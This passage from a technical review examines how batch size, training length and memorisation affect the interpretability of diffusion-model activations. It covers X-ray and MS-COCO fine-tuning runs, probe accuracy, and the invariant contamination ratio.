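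The bird experiments may be another example. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the language model in their 2022 experiments uses a BERT tokeniser. CLIP has its own tokeniser, whereas the first text-to-image model from Stable Diffusion's developers used BERT's and trained its text encoder together with the denoiser. The description is too brief to be sure that this was the model in the bird experiments. If it was, it reached an AUC-ROC of 97.1% without contrastive training. The 2023 paper suspects that learning the text vectors and image generation together is too difficult on X-rays, but the bird result would mean that it is not too difficult in general.

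### Steps, batches and passes through the data

A comparison of batch sizes also has to account for how often each model sees its data. With $S$ steps, the number of passes through a dataset of $M$ images is

$$\text{passes}=\frac{B\times S}{M}$$

For the fine-tuning runs, the published settings give these figures.

| Run | Text encoder | Batch size | Steps | Images processed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
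| X-rays, 2023 | trained | 256 | 60,000 | 15.4 million | 94 |
| X-rays, 2023 | frozen | 256 | 30,000 | 7.7 million | 47 |
| X-rays, 2022 | frozen | 256 | 60,000 | 15.4 million | about 96 |
| X-rays, standard view only | frozen | 128 | 30,000 | 3.8 million | more than 23 |
| MS-COCO, short run | one of each | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1.6 |
| MS-COCO, long run | one of each | 16 | 150,000 | 2.4 million | 24 |

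In the 2023 comparison, the model with a frozen encoder trained for 30,000 steps and its maps scored an AUC-ROC of 79%, while the one with a trained encoder trained for 60,000 steps and scored 54%. The longer training could therefore have contributed to the lower score. The 2022 model in the third row also trained for 60,000 steps, but with a frozen encoder, and its maps still reached 79.6%. The two papers may have started from different versions of the model, so the match isn't perfect, but longer training alone is unlikely to explain the lower score.

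All of these runs used batches far smaller than 2,048, and most kept or regained good maps. Even with a trained text encoder and a batch of 16, localisation on MS-COCO had almost recovered by the end of the long run. A small batch therefore does not prevent a model from adjusting text and image representations together. But all of the runs started from weights trained with large batches, so a large batch may be needed to build the representation but not to maintain it.

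Testing that would require training from the beginning, and the effect of batch size would be easy to confuse with that of training length. If the long MS-COCO run had used a batch of 2,048 for the same 150,000 steps, it would have processed 307 million images, or about 3,100 passes through the dataset instead of 24, so any difference in the maps could come from the extra passes. Processing the same number of images as the original run would take only about 1,170 steps at that batch size, which might be too few for the weights to change much. A fair test would compare the models both after the same number of images and after the same number of steps, and adjust the learning rate for each batch size.

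### Experiments that varied the batch

Several studies have varied the batch size when training diffusion models, but they measured image quality or memorisation, not whether the activations were interpretable.

*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports the experiment closest to Stable Diffusion in an appendix. The experiment trained a slimmer version of the Stable Diffusion XL U-Net with batch sizes of 2,048 and 4,096 and kept the other settings the same. At the same number of steps, the larger batch gave better scores and a smoother FID curve, but it had also processed twice as many images (about 410 million versus 205 million after 100,000 steps). A comparison at equal numbers of images would match the larger batch at step 100,000 with the smaller one at step 200,000.

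Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, compare batch sizes in terms of images. They trained U-Nets with batches of 16, 32, 64 and 128 on subsets of CIFAR-10 small enough that the models would eventually memorise them. They took memorisation to start when the loss on new images separates from the loss on training images.

Memorisation began after about the same number of images at every batch size, so a model with a batch size of 128 reached that point in about an eighth as many steps as one with a batch size of 16. Once memorisation had started, it also progressed at about the same rate across batch sizes. This surprised Marion and Wu, who had thought the extra randomness of small batches might slow memorisation.

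Smaller batches produced better images. Quality was measured as the smallest distance between generated and real images, in the features of the Inception network, at any time before memorisation began. Higher learning rates, which also make updates more random, improved quality too. This may be because random updates keep the network away from solutions that depend on very precise weights. But the existing theory describes the solution that training ends at, whereas this benefit appeared during training.

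One would expect the opposite if random error in the updates mainly did harm. Yao and colleagues trace poor representations to this randomness, and their theory suggests that larger batches should help. The two findings could both be true, since one concerns image quality and the other concerns activations.

Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) observed smoother training with larger batches in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, but they changed the hardware setup at the same time and warn against attributing the effect to batch size alone.

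*Guided Score identity Distillation for Data-Free One-Step Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) covers the widest range of batch sizes. It distils a text-to-image model into a one-step generator, and batches of 64 and 8,192 gave comparable FID and CLIP scores. Training on 10 million images takes about 156,000 updates with the smaller batch and about 1,220 with the larger one. The learning rate was four times higher for the larger batch. This is good evidence that image quality can be insensitive to batch size over a range that includes 2,048, at least in distillation, where the generator learns from an already trained model.

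The evidence on how batch size affects interpretability is indirect. A limited search found no study that trained otherwise identical text-to-image models with different batch sizes and compared their attention maps, editing directions or sparse autoencoder features. The U-Nets of Mei and colleagues were all trained with a batch size of 2,048 but differed in how well they interpolated between prompts, and in the *Abra* models batch size rose with model size.

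### How order appears during training

The length of training has a clearer connection to the activations, because researchers can save a model at many points during training and compare the saved versions. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) did this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, using pictures simple enough that researchers know exactly what the model should represent. Each picture is a 32 × 32 grid with one blurred spot, and the prompt is the spot's horizontal and vertical position.

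They recorded the activations of a U-Net layer, reduced them to three dimensions with UMAP, and checked how well a linear formula could recover the two positions. They avoided the bottleneck because its signal had faded in most of their models, which is another reason not to assume that h-space holds the most useful information in every U-Net.

Training went through three phases:

| Phase | Activations | Generated pictures |
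|---|---|---|
| A | no visible structure | no spot, several spots, or one in the wrong place |
| B | roughly a two-dimensional sheet, with positions out of order | usually one spot, in the wrong place |
| C | an ordered sheet that follows the two positions | one spot, in the right place |

In phase B, the model already represents that a picture has one spot that can vary in two ways, but it has not yet matched this variation to the prompt. A researcher who examined the model at this stage might conclude that the architecture does not produce interpretable activations, when the model only needed more training.

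Models reached phase C earlier when they trained on more varied data. With positions 0.1 pixels apart, the dataset has about 102,400 pictures, and with positions one pixel apart it has about 1,024. All models trained for 320,000 steps, so those with the smaller dataset saw each picture about 100 times as often. They still learned the ordered sheet more slowly, although they often learned it eventually.

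Within the ordered sheet, the model seems to have learned horizontal and vertical position as one combined property. Liang and colleagues spaced the horizontal positions 0.1 pixels apart and the vertical ones a full pixel apart, and expected the model to learn the horizontal position faster. Instead, the activations came to represent both at about the same rate, and the generated spots were generally more accurate vertically. A combined representation matters for editing because researchers hope to find a separate direction for each property.

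UMAP can distort distances, so an orderly three-dimensional plot does not guarantee orderly activations. The study's network also receives the true positions as an input to every block, which makes them easier to find in its activations. The researchers trained each model three times and kept the most accurate run, but some of the other runs never formed an ordered sheet.

### When longer training makes activations worse

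On a small dataset, more training eventually harms the representations. Li, Zhang and colleagues, whose theory explains why probes work best at a moderate noise level, also trained U-Nets on only 4,096 pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The best probe accuracy over all noise levels, measured throughout training, rose at first, then fell as the models began to copy their training pictures. FID also improved and then got worse.

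On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy clearly peaked at moderate noise until the model had processed about 7.5 million images, or some 1,800 passes through the data. Memorisation removes this peak. By 15 million images, the generated pictures increasingly resembled training pictures, and the probes did best on the cleanest inputs. A model that recognises individual pictures relies less on the features they share, and noise makes individual pictures harder to recognise.

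Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, measure the same decline without labels. They make several versions of each training picture with different crops and noise, and record the activations. The average over the versions is the part of the representation that belongs to the picture, and the deviations from it are side effects of the crop and the noise. For each of $d$ directions in activation space, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the averages divided by the variance of the deviations. The invariant contamination ratio is

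$$\text{ICR}=\frac{1}{1+\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i}$$

and lower is better. If two directions have ratios of 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the ICR is 0.33. If the ratios fall to 1 and 0.5, the ICR rises to 0.57.

The ICR and FID both fell steadily when models trained on all of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. When models trained on only 4,096 images from CIFAR-10, or 10,000 or 20,000 from ImageNet, the ICR fell and then rose. The rise began before the models produced many copies of training images, which Li, Jia and colleagues counted by comparing 10,000 generated images with the training set. A developer could therefore use the ICR to decide when to stop training.

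The variance of the activations grew throughout training on both the full and the reduced CIFAR-10 data. With the full data, most of the growth came from differences between pictures. With the reduced set of 4,096 pictures, those differences stopped growing while the effects of crops and noise kept increasing. A picture's nearest neighbours in activation space were similar to it in content midway through training, but less so near the beginning and after heavy memorisation.

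Probe accuracy and the ICR test interpretability only indirectly. An activation can be stable under cropping and noise without corresponding to anything a person could name. But features that increasingly depend on the crop and the noise would probably be harder to name and less reliable for editing.

Memorisation probably does not explain the bad attention maps of the X-ray model with a trained text encoder. That model made 94 passes through its data, whereas the CIFAR-10 model still showed a clear peak after 1,800. Marion and Wu found that the number of images a model processes before it starts memorising is proportional to the size of the dataset, so it is reasonable to compare the models by passes. They also found that larger models memorise sooner, and Stable Diffusion is much larger than these U-Nets, so the margin may be smaller than it looks. The 2022 X-ray model is stronger evidence,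 because it made about as many passes with a frozen encoder and kept its good attention maps.
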